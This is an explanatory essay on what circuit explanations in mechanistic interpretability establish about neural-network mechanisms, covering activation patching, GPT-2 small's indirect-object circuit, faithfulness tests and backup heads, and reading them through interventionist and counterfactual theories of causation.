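# What circuit explanations of neural networks establish about mechanism, under different theories of causation

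## What a circuit is and what can be claimed for it

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of which parts of a trained neural network produce which behaviour. Its typical result is a circuit, a small subset of the network's components and connections that researchers say produces one particular behaviour, such as making a verb agree with its subject. This is a causal claim, and philosophers and statisticians have several theories of what causal claims mean. They disagree over whether an account of causes must describe how the parts of a system work or need only record what happens when someone changes one of them. What a circuit establishes about a network's mechanism therefore depends partly on which theory of causation one accepts.

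### How a transformer passes information along

Most circuit studies concern transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models. A language model takes text and gives every possible next token (a word or a piece of one) a score called a logit. The higher a token's logit, the higher the probability the model assigns to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes how a transformer gets from the text to the logits, and later circuit studies build on this description.

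The model first turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. This vector starts a running total for that token's position, called the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the current total and adds the result back, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original vector and everything earlier layers have added. Layers affect one another through the stream, which does no computing of its own. Researchers say that components "read from" and "write to" it.

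Two kinds of component add to the stream, attention heads and feed-forward layers (also called MLPs). Attention heads, several of which work in parallel in each layer, move information between token positions. For position i, a head computes a weight A_ij for each position j up to and including i, then adds the weighted sum W_O Σ_j A_ij W_V x_j to the stream at i. Here x_j is the stream at position j, and W_V and W_O are learned matrices. Feed-forward layers transform the stream at each position separately, using thousands of neurons. After the last layer, the model converts the stream at the final position into logits.

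Researchers draw all this as a graph in which the nodes are heads and feed-forward layers, and an edge connects two components wherever the later one takes in what the earlier one has added. A circuit is a part of this graph. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) explicitly define a circuit operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers a substantial fraction of the full model's performance on a task. They note that the circuit found varies with how researchers define the graph, select the edges and score the result. Nodes can also be finer than a head (single neurons, or features that a separate tool has learned to pick out) or coarser (whole layers). *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) argues that researchers should treat the choice of nodes as a hypothesis. Promising results for single neurons do not show that the network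 organises the behaviour neuron by neuron.

### Activation patching

A competent model continues "The manager" with "is" and "The managers" with "are". Switching off components one at a time may identify not only those that handle this difference but also those that matter for reasons unrelated to number, such as detecting that the text is English or that a verb is due. Activation patching avoids this problem by using a pair of prompts that differ in only one respect. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes the procedure.

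1. Run the model on "The manager", the clean prompt, and save its activations, the numbers that each component puts out.
2. Run it on "The managers", the corrupted prompt, and note the logit difference: the logit of "is" minus the logit of "are".
3. Run "The managers" again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from "The manager", and let the rest of the computation proceed as usual.
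4. Measure how far the logit difference has moved towards its clean value.
5. Do the same for the next component.

This is denoising, in which the experimenter patches a clean value into a corrupted run and looks for patches that restore the clean answer. In noising, the experimenter does the reverse, running the model on "The manager", overwriting a component with its value from "The managers", and looking for patches that break the preference for "is". Heimersheim and Nanda take a positive denoising result to show that the patched activation was sufficient to restore the behaviour, and a positive noising result to show that it was necessary to maintain it.

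Noising and denoising can identify different components. Suppose the model prefers "is" only when two heads both carry a singular signal. Noising either head breaks the preference, but denoising just one doesn't restore it, because the other still carries the plural. If one singular signal is enough, denoising either head restores the preference, while noising only one has no effect. An experimenter who patches in only one direction can therefore miss parts of the circuit. Denoising can also hide the contribution of earlier components. A late component's activation in a clean run already reflects their clean outputs, so patching in that activation alone can restore the answer even though the earlier components did most of the computation.

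Which components are found also depends on the pair of prompts. Patching between "The manager" and "The managers" will locate components that deal with number, but not those that make a verb likely, because those behave alike on both prompts. The logit difference can also be misleading, because a patch that damages the model indiscriminately lowers the logit of the wrong answer, which looks like a partial recovery of the right one.

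Yao, Boguraev and colleagues (2026) studied this choice of verb in *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit*, using pythia-1b, an open language model with 16 layers. Their main prompts put words between subject and verb ("The key to the cabinet", "The keys to the cabinet"), so information about the subject's number has to move from the noun's position to the last one. Their circuit has 18 neurons and one attention head. Their measure is the log of the ratio between the probabilities of the two verbs, which averaged +3.48 on the original prompts and −3.48 on the prompts with the opposite number. When they ran the original prompts but gave the circuit its activations from the opposite ones, the measure fell to −2.29. This drop of 5.77 is 83% of the 6.96-point difference between the two averages, and they call this percentage the circuit's sufficiency. When they replaced the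 circuit's activations with averages, the measure fell from 3.48 to 0.76, a loss of 78%, which they call its necessity.

Replacing activations with averages is one kind of ablation, which means removing a component's contribution. Zero ablation sets the activation to zero, though zero has no special meaning inside a network. Mean ablation, which Yao and colleagues used, sets it to its average over a dataset. Resample ablation, also called interchange ablation, uses the activation from another input, and is the same as noising when that input is the corrupted prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe a variant of denoising that creates the corrupted run by adding random noise to the prompt's embeddings, and they warn that its results are very sensitive to the amount of noise. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) reports that critics of zero and mean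 ablation argue that both take the network too far from any state it could actually be in. If so, part of the measured effect may come from that unusual state.

Researchers usually test a candidate circuit as a whole by ablating everything outside it and comparing what is left with the full network. A circuit's faithfulness is how closely it alone reproduces the full network's behaviour. The score depends on the ablation, the measure of output and what counts as "the circuit alone". Many studies keep every outgoing connection of the circuit's components, including connections that the search had rejected. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that this lenient practice raised a circuit's apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points over a test that kept only the selected connections. Size also matters, because a circuit that contained the whole network would be perfectly faithful but explain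 nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda consider recovering 80% of the performance with 1% of the components a better result than recovering 90% with 10% of them.

### Five claims

Papers that report such experiments make claims of different strengths, and a single paper may make a modest claim in its results and a bolder one in its abstract. *On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024), a second study of verb agreement, used denoising on Gemma 2B, a small model from Google. At the last position, one attention head in layer 13 had a larger effect on the verb than any other head. Below are five claims that someone might make about that head or its circuit, from weakest to strongest, each with a sentence that would express it.

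1. The component affects the output: "Patching this head shifts the model's preference between 'is' and 'are'."
2. It caused this output: "The model continued 'The managers' with 'are' because of what this head added to the stream."
3. It is part of the mechanism: "This head is one of the working parts by which the model makes verbs agree."
4. The circuit carries out a named algorithm: "The circuit registers the subject's number, copies it to the last position and raises the matching verb form."
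5. No rival account fits: "No other circuit or algorithm explains the model's agreement behaviour as well as this one."

The claims are ranked by how much evidence each needs, not by logical entailment, since a head could belong to the mechanism and still have made no difference on a particular prompt.

Patching directly supports the claim of an effect for the prompts and replacement values that the experimenter tried. A claim about a single output needs more evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, sort claims by the three rungs of the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder: what goes with what, what changes when one intervenes, and what would have happened in a particular case had something been different. Evidence from one rung does not establish a claim on the next. For example, an average shift over 200 prompts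 is compatible with no shift on a given prompt. On their reading, circuit discovery shows the effect of a chosen ablation, which is not enough to locate the behaviour in one place.

An effect on the output does not show that a component is a working part either. In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026) patched activations from a recording of a vacuum cleaner into a sound classifier's run on the sound of rain. Patching any one of the first three feed-forward modules was enough to change the answer from rain to vacuum cleaner. They conclude that these early layers are causally responsible for the prediction. That may be true, but the result fits equally well with modules that do something specific to vacuum cleaners and with modules that only pass on whatever information about the sound the early network has extracted. *From Approximation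 to Emergence* (2026) calls the evidence for a circuit strong only when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to examples not used in the search.

To name an algorithm, researchers have to say what the activations represent. Ferrando and Costa-jussà partly did this. They found that the head's output separates singular from plural subjects along a single direction, and that one downstream neuron promotes plural verbs when its activation is positive and singular verbs when it is negative. When they added the direction found in English sentences to the head's output on Spanish ones, the model's preferred verb switched from singular to plural. This is better evidence than a patching score alone, because interpreting the direction as subject number led to a falsifiable prediction about new sentences.

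The claim that no rival fits differs from the other claims in its logical form. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) explains the difference in terms of size. One example, however it was found, is enough to show that some circuit of at most a given size suffices, but showing that no smaller circuit suffices requires ruling out all the smaller ones. Yao and colleagues do not attempt this. They say their circuit is not guaranteed to be the sparsest, and they deny that it is the complete mechanism, since a second head and some neurons at the preposition also carry information about number.

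### What researchers mean by "mechanism"

The word "mechanism" in these claims has no settled meaning. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term "mechanistic interpretability" to Chris Olah, who introduced it in 2020 to distinguish circuit analysis from methods that highlight the pixels an image classifier responds to. The paper identifies four uses of "mechanistic". The narrow technical use covers work that discovers causal mechanisms inside a network, and the broad technical use covers any description of a network's internals. The two cultural uses refer to the work of one research community or to the whole field of interpretability.

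Even in its narrow technical use, "mechanism" is held to several standards. Saphra and Wiegreffe explain that in a causal model, a mechanism is a function that takes some variables to others, so each step of a network's computation already qualifies. Some researchers require a complete causal pathway from input to output, which excludes most of the field's early results. Cirillo and colleagues require only a set of components that activate on certain inputs and trigger the behaviour. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) recommend that the field adopt the sense used by philosophers of science, in which a mechanism is a set of entities and activities organised so as to produce a phenomenon. "We found the mechanism" can therefore be a claim about effects in one paper and about organised working parts in another.

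### Why the mechanism is in doubt when every weight is open to view

Unlike a neuroscientist studying a brain, anyone with a copy of pythia-1b can read every weight in it and repeat every step of its computation exactly. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) accept in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that a network's own computation graph can therefore be treated as the full causal graph of how it gets from input to output. Nobody disputes that graph, but it is far too large to understand (pythia-1b has over 130,000 feed-forward neurons, besides its attention heads), so researchers look for a simpler graph that keeps only what matters. They disagree about which simpler description is true of the network.

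A model's behaviour does not determine which description of its mechanism is correct. Yao and colleagues followed pythia-1b through its training and found that it had learned agreement by step 2,000, with 99.0% accuracy, when two heads in layer 15 carried nearly all the information about number. By step 18,000 a head in layer 13 had become the most important, and it remained so to the end of training, when accuracy was 94.8%. Performance had changed little, even though the model was relying on different heads. Intervening on the model's internals can rule out more descriptions, but it cannot distinguish between those that predict the results of the interventions equally well. Joshi and colleagues compare this to having two iron filings, one of them magnetised, that look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet.

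Williams and colleagues would go further and give up the search for one correct way of dividing a network into parts. They treat a decomposition as a tool that suits some purposes better than others, much as biologists describe cells, organs and whole animals without asking which description is the real one. That seems right for descriptions at different levels of detail. But when two descriptions predict different outputs for the same intervention, at most one of them can be right about that intervention.

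Theories of causation differ on what a simpler description must get right to be true. Counterfactual theories, which go back to the philosopher David Lewis, hold that one event causes another when the second would not have happened without the first, or when a chain of such dependences links them. Interventionists such as James Woodward hold that one variable causes another if some intervention on the first would change the second. Pearl's structural approach represents a system as a set of equations, one for each variable, and uses them to work out what any intervention would do. In the potential-outcomes framework of the statistician Donald Rubin, a causal effect is the difference between the outcomes a unit would have under two different treatments, whatever happens between treatment and outcome. Mechanistic theories require an explanation to cover what happens in between, by showing how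 organised parts and their activities bring the outcome about.

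## The indirect-object circuit and interventionist theories

Activation patching changes one variable inside a network and records what happens to another, which is close to how interventionists define causation. James Woodward set out the theory most fully in *Making Things Happen* (2003), with ordinary scientific experiments in mind. A good test of the theory is a circuit in GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, that picks out the person who receives something in a sentence. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) described this circuit in what was then the most detailed account of a natural behaviour in a language model, and other researchers have been retesting that account since.

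### Woodward's account

Woodward defines three kinds of cause in terms of what interventions would do. X is a total cause of Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y or the probabilities of Y's values. This definition doesn't require an account of what happens between X and Y.

In *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*, Millière and Buckner define X as a direct cause of Y if and only if some possible intervention on X would change Y while all other variables in the system stay fixed. For Woodward, whether a cause is direct depends on which variables are under consideration. A switch directly causes a lamp to light if the switch and lamp are the only variables, but not if the current in the wire is also a variable.

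X is a contributing cause of Y if a chain of direct causes runs from X to Y, and some intervention on X would change Y while everything off the chain is held fixed. A contributing cause may not be a total cause, because its effects along different chains can cancel. For example, contraceptive pills can cause blood clots, but they also prevent pregnancy, which itself causes clots. If the two effects balanced exactly, taking the pill would not change the overall risk of clots, so the pill would be a contributing cause of clots but not a total cause.

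Not every way of changing X counts as an intervention. If I is whatever does the changing, Woodward sets four conditions.

1. I causes X to take its new value.
2. I takes over completely, so that X no longer depends on its usual causes.
3. I affects Y only by way of X.
4. I is statistically independent of every other cause of Y that acts by a route bypassing X.

A drug trial violates the third condition if the injection itself relieves pain, and it violates the fourth if doctors give the drug mainly to patients who would have recovered anyway.

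Woodward calls a causal generalisation invariant if it would still hold when someone intervened on the variables it relates, and he treats invariance as a matter of degree. For example, the extension of a spring is proportional to the force on it only up to a point. Within that range the rule still explains the extension, because we can use it to work out what would have happened under a different force. A rule that held under no interventions would be a mere correlation. A rule explains more if it holds under more interventions and more changes in background conditions. For a circuit, this means asking over what range of patches and prompts the reported relation holds.

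### How GPT-2 small picks the right name

Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues generated such sentences from 15 templates and scored the model by the logit of the indirect object (Mary) minus the logit of the subject (John). Across 100,000 sentences, this difference averaged 3.56, and the indirect object had the higher logit 99.3% of the time. For comparison, they filled the same templates with three different names ("When Anna and Paul went to the store, Kate gave a drink to"), so that no name repeats and no single answer is correct.

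Ordinary patching measures a head's total effect, including any effect through later heads. Wang and colleagues introduced path patching to find which heads affect the output directly. It measures the influence of one head, the sender, through one later point in the network, the receiver.

1. Run the original sentence and the three-name sentence, and save the activations from both.
2. Run the original sentence again with every head frozen at its original value, except the sender, which takes its value from the three-name sentence. The feed-forward layers recompute as normal. Record what the receiver would now take in.
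3. Run the original sentence a last time, overwrite only the receiver with the recorded value, and let everything after it respond.
4. Compare the logit difference with that of the unpatched run.

When the receiver is the end of the residual stream, path patching comes close to Woodward's test for a direct cause. Woodward defines direct causes relative to a chosen set of variables. Here the set includes attention heads but not feed-forward layers, so an effect that passes through a feed-forward layer still counts as direct. When the receivers are other heads, path patching finds the heads that act through them, which is evidence of contributing causes earlier in the network.

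Three heads in layers 9 and 10 (counting from 0) directly raise the logit difference. They attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it to the output, so Wang and colleagues called them name movers. Two other heads lower the logit of the name they attend to, possibly as a hedge against confident mistakes. Wang and colleagues then looked for heads that affect the name movers' queries, the vectors with which a head selects the positions it attends to. They found four in layers 7 and 8, which alter the queries so that the name movers attend less to "John". By repeating this procedure, they identified 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes.

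| Class | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | At the word after the first "John", record that "John" came before it |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and signal the repetition |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to the word after the first one and send a similar signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the last position, pick up that signal and steer the name movers away from "John" |
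| Name mover | 3 | Attend to "Mary" and raise its logit |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Take over the name movers' job if those are removed |

Wang and colleagues claim that these heads carry out a three-step algorithm: find all the names so far, discard any that appear more than once, and output the one that remains.

"Interpretability in the Wild" then tested the circuit on three criteria, including faithfulness, which is how closely the circuit alone matches the full model's performance. To measure this, it replaced the outputs of the heads outside the circuit with their averages over sentences that used the same template but had three different names. These averages keep what the sentences share, such as their grammar and the fact that a name comes next, but remove the information about which name is correct. The logit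 difference between the correct name and the repeated one was 3.56 in the full model and 3.10 with the circuit alone, or 87% of the full model's value.

A faithful circuit could still omit a second group of heads that does the same job. The completeness test checks for this by removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model, which should still perform alike. They did when the removed heads were a random set or a whole class, but a search for the worst sets found gaps of up to 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference. The third criterion, minimality, requires each head to make a difference once some suitable set of others is removed. All 26 heads did, some by little more than 1% of the original logit difference.

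Wang and colleagues also tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, without the negative and backup name movers. On the faithfulness test, it came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the circuit they proposed, but it did clearly worse on the easier completeness tests. A high faithfulness score is therefore weak evidence that a circuit has all its parts.

### Is a patch an intervention?

A patch meets Woodward's first two conditions by construction. The experimenter's code sets the head's output, and nothing earlier in the network then affects that output.

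The third condition also holds, provided that X is the head's activation. The code directly changes only that activation, so any later changes result from it. Drugs and brain stimulation are rarely this precise. But researchers usually want to make claims about what the activation represents, and for those claims the condition can fail. Suppose the claim is that S-inhibition heads send the name mover heads information about the position where the repeated name first appeared. A patch from a sentence with three different names changes that information, but it also changes the information they send about the name itself, and either change could produce the effect.

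Wang and colleagues built sentences that changed the position and the name's identity, separately and together, and patched in the S-inhibition heads' outputs from those sentences. Inverting the position took the logit difference from 3.55 to −0.99, inverting the name's identity took it to 1.77, and inverting both took it to −3.16, which is almost as strong a preference for "John" as the model originally had for "Mary". The formula 2.31P + 0.99T fits the results with an average error of 7% of the original logit difference, where P is 1 for the original position and −1 for the inverted one, and T is 1 for the original name, −1 for the inverted one and 0 for an unrelated name. This formula is more useful to an interventionist than a list of important heads because it predicts how far the output will move under each of several interventions.

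An experimenter could break the fourth condition by patching only sentences the model would have failed on anyway. Comparing patched and unpatched runs of the same sentence avoids this, because all other influences on the output start out the same in both runs.

So a patch on a head's activation passes all four tests, but none of them requires the new value to be one that the system would reach by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that a patch can easily produce a state that no input would. Suppose a network's natural states fill a disc of radius r. Take one state at the disc's right-hand edge and another at its top, and combine the horizontal coordinate of the first with the vertical coordinate of the second. The new point lies r√2 from the centre, outside the disc, although both coordinates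 came from natural states. They prove that with enough patches this must happen for almost any shape except a box aligned with the axes.

Grant and colleagues found that this also happens in practice. They examined three methods: shifting activations by an average difference, rebuilding them from learned features, and swapping learned subspaces between inputs. In each case, the altered states differed from natural states more than natural states differ from one another. They did not study the head patches that Wang and colleagues used, but their reasoning should carry over, because a patched head has a value from one sentence while its neighbours have values from another. Mean ablation has the further problem that it inserts an average no input produces, as Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*.

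Some of these departures are harmless. If W is the next layer's weight matrix, h the natural state and v the departure from it, then W(h + v) = Wh whenever Wv = 0, so the layer's output does not change. Other departures activate pathways that ordinary inputs do not, and the output may then match the experimenter's prediction for a reason unrelated to how the network normally works. Grant and colleagues stress that whether a departure is harmful depends on the claim being made. A departure that does not affect the output can still mislead someone making a claim about an intermediate layer.

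On Woodward's theory, a patch still counts as an intervention even if it puts the network in an unnatural state. The experimenter learns what the network does under that patch. Inferring from this how the network handles ordinary sentences is risky, because it assumes that the relation is invariant across unnatural and ordinary states.

Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced activations with those from three-name sentences. Removing the 26 circuit heads this way lowered the logit difference by 4.75, while removing all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. If the circuit did the task and the other heads played no part, removing them as well should hardly have made the drop smaller, so the result is evidence against that assumption. The researchers attribute the discrepancy to interactions between the circuit and the rest of the network.

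### How the result held up

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, repeated the faithfulness test with small changes of method. The score rose substantially when they cut individual connections outside the circuit instead of ablating whole heads. It fell when they used activations from single three-name sentences instead of averages, and again when they ablated at every word position instead of specific ones. The version closest to the original hypothesis, which cuts connections at specific positions, had a median score well over 100%. A score that high means the circuit prefers "Mary" much more strongly than the model does, so it does not reproduce the model's behavior.

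Scores also depended on the choice of sentences. They were higher when the repeated name came first ("When John and Mary went to the store, John") than when it came second. Even with the method fixed, scores varied widely between sentences. The middle half spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The outliers may mean little, since the percentage becomes very large when the model's own logit difference is close to zero. The spread in the middle half is harder to dismiss, and it means that the 87% is an average over many sentences on which the circuit does noticeably better or worse than the model.

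*Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) applied three strict statistical tests to six published circuits.

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should each outscore the other on about half of the inputs.
- Independence: once the circuit is gone, the performance of what remains should be statistically unrelated to that of the full model.
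- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a useless one that the researchers had added at random.

Two circuits that programmers had written into a transformer by hand passed all three tests. Of the four that researchers had discovered in trained models, one passed two tests and another passed one. The indirect-object circuit failed all three, and about 20% of its connections could be removed with little loss of faithfulness. This is consistent with Wang and colleagues' finding on minimality, which concerned heads, because a head can be needed even if some of its connections are not. The equivalence test is also harsh, because it is based on how often the circuit does worse than the model and not on how much worse it does, so a circuit that was always very slightly worse would fail.

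The circuit did well on a less demanding comparison, where it was significantly more faithful than random subnetworks, even ones with 90% of the model's connections. Shi and colleagues conclude that the published circuits fall short of the ideal but are far from random.

Averages can also hide the inputs on which a circuit fails completely. In *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) searched for such inputs. They paired 1,000 ordinary sentences with 1,000 corrupted ones in every combination, and for each of the million pairs they compared the full model's probabilities for the next word with the circuit's. The KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match and grows as they differ, averaged 5.15 for the indirect-object circuit and reached 14.64 at worst. The worst cases often involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suspect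 that heads outside the circuit, inactive in most contexts, become active when the object being given is romantic.

This test was more demanding than the original in two ways. The corrupted sentence could differ in place and object as well as names, and the KL divergence covers the whole vocabulary, so a circuit could rank "Mary" far above "John" and still score badly. Another GPT-2 small circuit, one that completes "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year, had a worst score of only 5.31, and its top answer matched the model's even in its ten worst cases. Yet that circuit had failed all three of Shi and colleagues' strict tests, so how good a circuit looks depends heavily on the test.

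### "Compared with what?"

Interventionists have a reply to much of this. On their view, a causal claim always involves a contrast, where X having one value *rather than another* makes a difference to Y. A plant may grow faster at 20°C than at 5°C and perhaps slower than at 25°C, and these findings don't conflict. Causal claims also hold over a range of conditions, as with the spring. If so, a circuit's scores of 87% under one ablation and over 100% under another don't conflict either, because the two ablations test different contrasts or conditions.

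Miller and colleagues reached nearly the same position by experiment. They studied a tiny transformer compiled from a short program, so they knew exactly how it worked. One of its connections carries only the positions of the words, which are the same for every input. The connection counts as part of the circuit if its signal is set to zero, which destroys the information, but not if the signal is replaced with its value from another input, which changes nothing. They conclude that one cannot say which circuit is best for a set of prompts without specifying the ablation. In the indirect-object case, they recommend zero ablation to anyone who wants the circuit to include whatever determines that a name should come next, and mean ablation to anyone who takes that for granted.

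This seems right, but it does not justify every result. When researchers specify a circuit as a set of connections, they make a claim about connections, and removing whole heads tests a different claim, whatever the contrast. Relativity to a contrast doesn't help with the variation between sentences either. Once the ablation and templates are fixed, "this circuit reproduces the model's preference" is either true or false of a given sentence, and it is false of many. Kisses and necklaces were among the eight objects in the dataset that uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso used, so they were not unusual inputs. Researchers could narrow the range of sentences to exclude them, but a range chosen to exclude known failures doesn't help predict whether the circuit will work on a new sentence.

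The reply also weakens the explanation, because a claim with more qualifications explains less. "GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects with these 26 heads" becomes "on these templates, compared with three-name sentences, these heads account for most of the average preference". The qualified claim is still a causal generalisation, but it is not very invariant.

Some claims about single classes of head hold more widely. Wang and colleagues simulated what the name movers would write if they attended fully to a given name. In over 95% of cases, that name was among the five words they promoted most, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Two of the induction heads also showed their characteristic pattern on random strings of words, which contain no indirect objects. An interventionist can therefore be more confident about what some of the parts do than about how well the whole circuit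 accounts for the behaviour.

### How far up the five claims interventionism reaches

The claim that a component affects the output is very strongly supported. The patches are interventions by Woodward's standard, and many of the effects are large. Shi and colleagues confirmed that removing the circuit does more damage than removing an equally large random set of connections outside it.

The published effects are averages over hundreds of sentences, so to show that a head caused one particular output, a researcher would have to patch the head on that sentence. This is easy, and a clear change in the output would be good evidence. A null result would be hard to interpret, because the backup heads can make up for a missing name mover.

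Path patching shows that many of these heads are contributing causes along known routes, which is more than showing that they affect the output in some unexplained way. Anyone who thinks of a mechanism as a network of such routes may accept this as enough to make the heads part of the mechanism. Woodward also requires that it be possible to change how each part behaves without changing how the others behave.

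The evidence for the three-step algorithm is mixed. If the model discards repeated names, repeating both names should cause errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a short remark about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before John hands something over. Both names then appeared twice, and the model ranked the wrong name higher 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the added remark was about John instead, the model almost never erred. These results confirmed a prediction about sentences outside the original templates, and they are the best evidence that the model relies on repetition to choose the name.

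But the full model made those errors, and *Interpretability in the Wild* did not report how the circuit alone handles the same sentences. *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) tested this and found that the circuit chose the right name almost every time, outperforming the model it was meant to explain. A procedure that excludes every repeated name should have had no name left to output. One possible reason is that the circuit includes duplicate detectors only at the second "John", so ablating the other positions hides the repetition of "Mary". In that case, the circuit's correct answers would depend partly on which positions the researchers chose to keep, although the algorithm attributes them to the heads.

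Interventionism does not support the claim that only one account fits. The 13-head circuit was at least as faithful as the larger one, and a fifth of the larger circuit's connections were dispensable. The theory also gives no reason to expect a single correct circuit, since a circuit found with zero ablation and a different one found with mean ablation can both be correct, each for the contrast its ablation tests.

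## Backup heads and counterfactual theories

When Wang and colleagues removed all three name mover heads from GPT-2 small, the model's preference for "Mary" over "John" fell by only 5%. Yet in an ordinary run, these heads directly contribute more to that preference than any others, so it is unclear whether they caused the model to answer "Mary". Counterfactual theories of causation are meant for claims about particular events like this one, but they have always had difficulty with cases where a backup would have produced the same effect. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that interpretability researchers take the counterfactual theory for granted and therefore miss some causes in predictable ways.

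### Lewis on causes

In 1973, Lewis defined an event E as causally dependent on an event C if and only if E would have occurred if C had occurred, and would not have occurred if C had not. When both events did happen, the first conditional is trivially true, so only the second needs testing. To test it, Lewis considered the possible worlds most similar to ours in which C does not occur, and asked whether E occurs in them. A researcher studying a network can overwrite a head's output and run the prompt again instead of speculating about other worlds. But she still has to decide what it means for the head's activity "not to occur", and Lewis's definition doesn't specify which kind of ablation to use.

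Lewis held that dependence is enough for causation but not required. His reason was preemption, in which one event causes an effect that a backup would otherwise have produced. Suppose Suzy breaks a bottle with a rock, and Billy would have thrown his own rock if she hadn't. The bottle would have broken anyway, so its breaking doesn't depend on her throw. Lewis therefore counted one event as a cause of another whenever a chain of dependences connects them. By the time Suzy's rock is in mid-air, Billy has put his down, so the breaking depends on the rock's flight, and the flight depends on her throw.

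Chains of dependence don't help if Billy also throws and his rock arrives a moment too late, because at every point in the flight of Suzy's rock, the bottle would have broken without it. In 2000, Lewis offered a new account based on influence. C influences E if a range of small changes to C, to its timing or manner for example, would have changed whether, when or how E happened. A heavier rock from Suzy would have broken the bottle differently, but a heavier rock from Billy would have made no difference. But influence is very common. In a neural network, almost any component changes the logits a little, so researchers choose a threshold above which an effect counts. Mueller points out that this turns a matter of degree back into a yes-or-no question, which brings back the old problems.

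### Self-repair in language models

Wang and colleagues found the eight backup name movers by repeating their path patching after this removal and selecting the heads with the largest effects. In the intact model, four of the eight behave much like name movers, two copy both names about equally, and two mainly copy "John". Wang and colleagues suspected that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns to work without them.

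Dropout cannot be the whole explanation, because McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found similar behaviour in a model trained without it, a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured two effects of each layer. The direct effect is what the layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer. The total effect is how far that logit falls when they replace the layer's output with its output from another prompt. For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though removing a layer can also disrupt later layers that rely on it. In the middle layers, where compensation was strongest, later parts of the network made up for about 70% of the lost direct effect. At layer 23 of 32, a straight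 line fitted to the direct effect accounted for 92% of the variance in compensation.

This compensation happened in two ways. Sometimes a later attention layer contributed more than before, which McGrath and colleagues named the Hydra effect. In addition, some late feed-forward layers normally lower the logit of the preferred answer (McGrath and colleagues call this erasure), and they lowered it less once the attention layer was removed.

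Only the Hydra effect resembles preemption, but erasure can produce the same measurements. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and an inactive backup would add 0.7 if the head were missing. Removing the head lowers the logit by 0.3. Now suppose there is no backup, but a later layer cancels 70% of whatever the head adds. Removing the head also lowers the logit by 0.3, and its direct effect is 1 in both cases. With a backup, the head's whole contribution reaches the output, but with erasure only 0.3 of it does. To tell these cases apart, a researcher has to examine the later component in the intact run, where a backup adds nothing and an eraser already subtracts 0.7.

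Something like erasure is common even in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that layers in five of seven model families tend to reverse part of what the previous layer added. GPT-2 was one of the exceptions, so this pattern is unlikely to explain its backup heads.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, removed single heads from several models as they processed general text. They found self-repair there too, but it was partial and varied greatly from token to token, and sometimes the model did better without the head. Some of the repair came from rescaling rather than from a later component taking over. Before computing the logits, a transformer divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the division leaves the remaining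 contributions larger. Rushing and Nanda estimate, very roughly, that this alone makes up for 30% of a head's direct effect on average. It would be odd to call this preemption, since the division is not a backup for anything.

The evidence of preemption is better for GPT-2's backup heads. When Rushing and Nanda gave these heads the version of the residual stream that the name movers receive, the heads began to copy names. This fits a speculative account in which the first head able to do a job does it and leaves a signal that the job is done. On more general text, though, some of the backup heads copy names even with the name movers intact, so "backup" describes their role in one task.

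Vaidvanathan and colleagues found that three of the four backup heads that most resemble name movers had nearly the same effect whether or not the name movers were present. Another of the eight heads did behave like a backup, and its effect on the logit difference rose from 0.05 to 0.31 when they removed the name movers. So not all eight heads are clean examples of preemption.

### A head and its backup

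A model with two heads shows the problem without these complications. Let x be 1 if the prompt calls for a certain answer and 0 otherwise.

- A = x
- B = 1 if x = 1 and A = 0, and otherwise B = 0
- The output O = 1 if A = 1 or B = 1, and otherwise O = 0

On a clean prompt, x is 1, so A is active, B is inactive, and the model gives the answer. If we remove A, B becomes active and the model still gives the answer. So the answer doesn't depend on A, although A was the only head that helped produce it.

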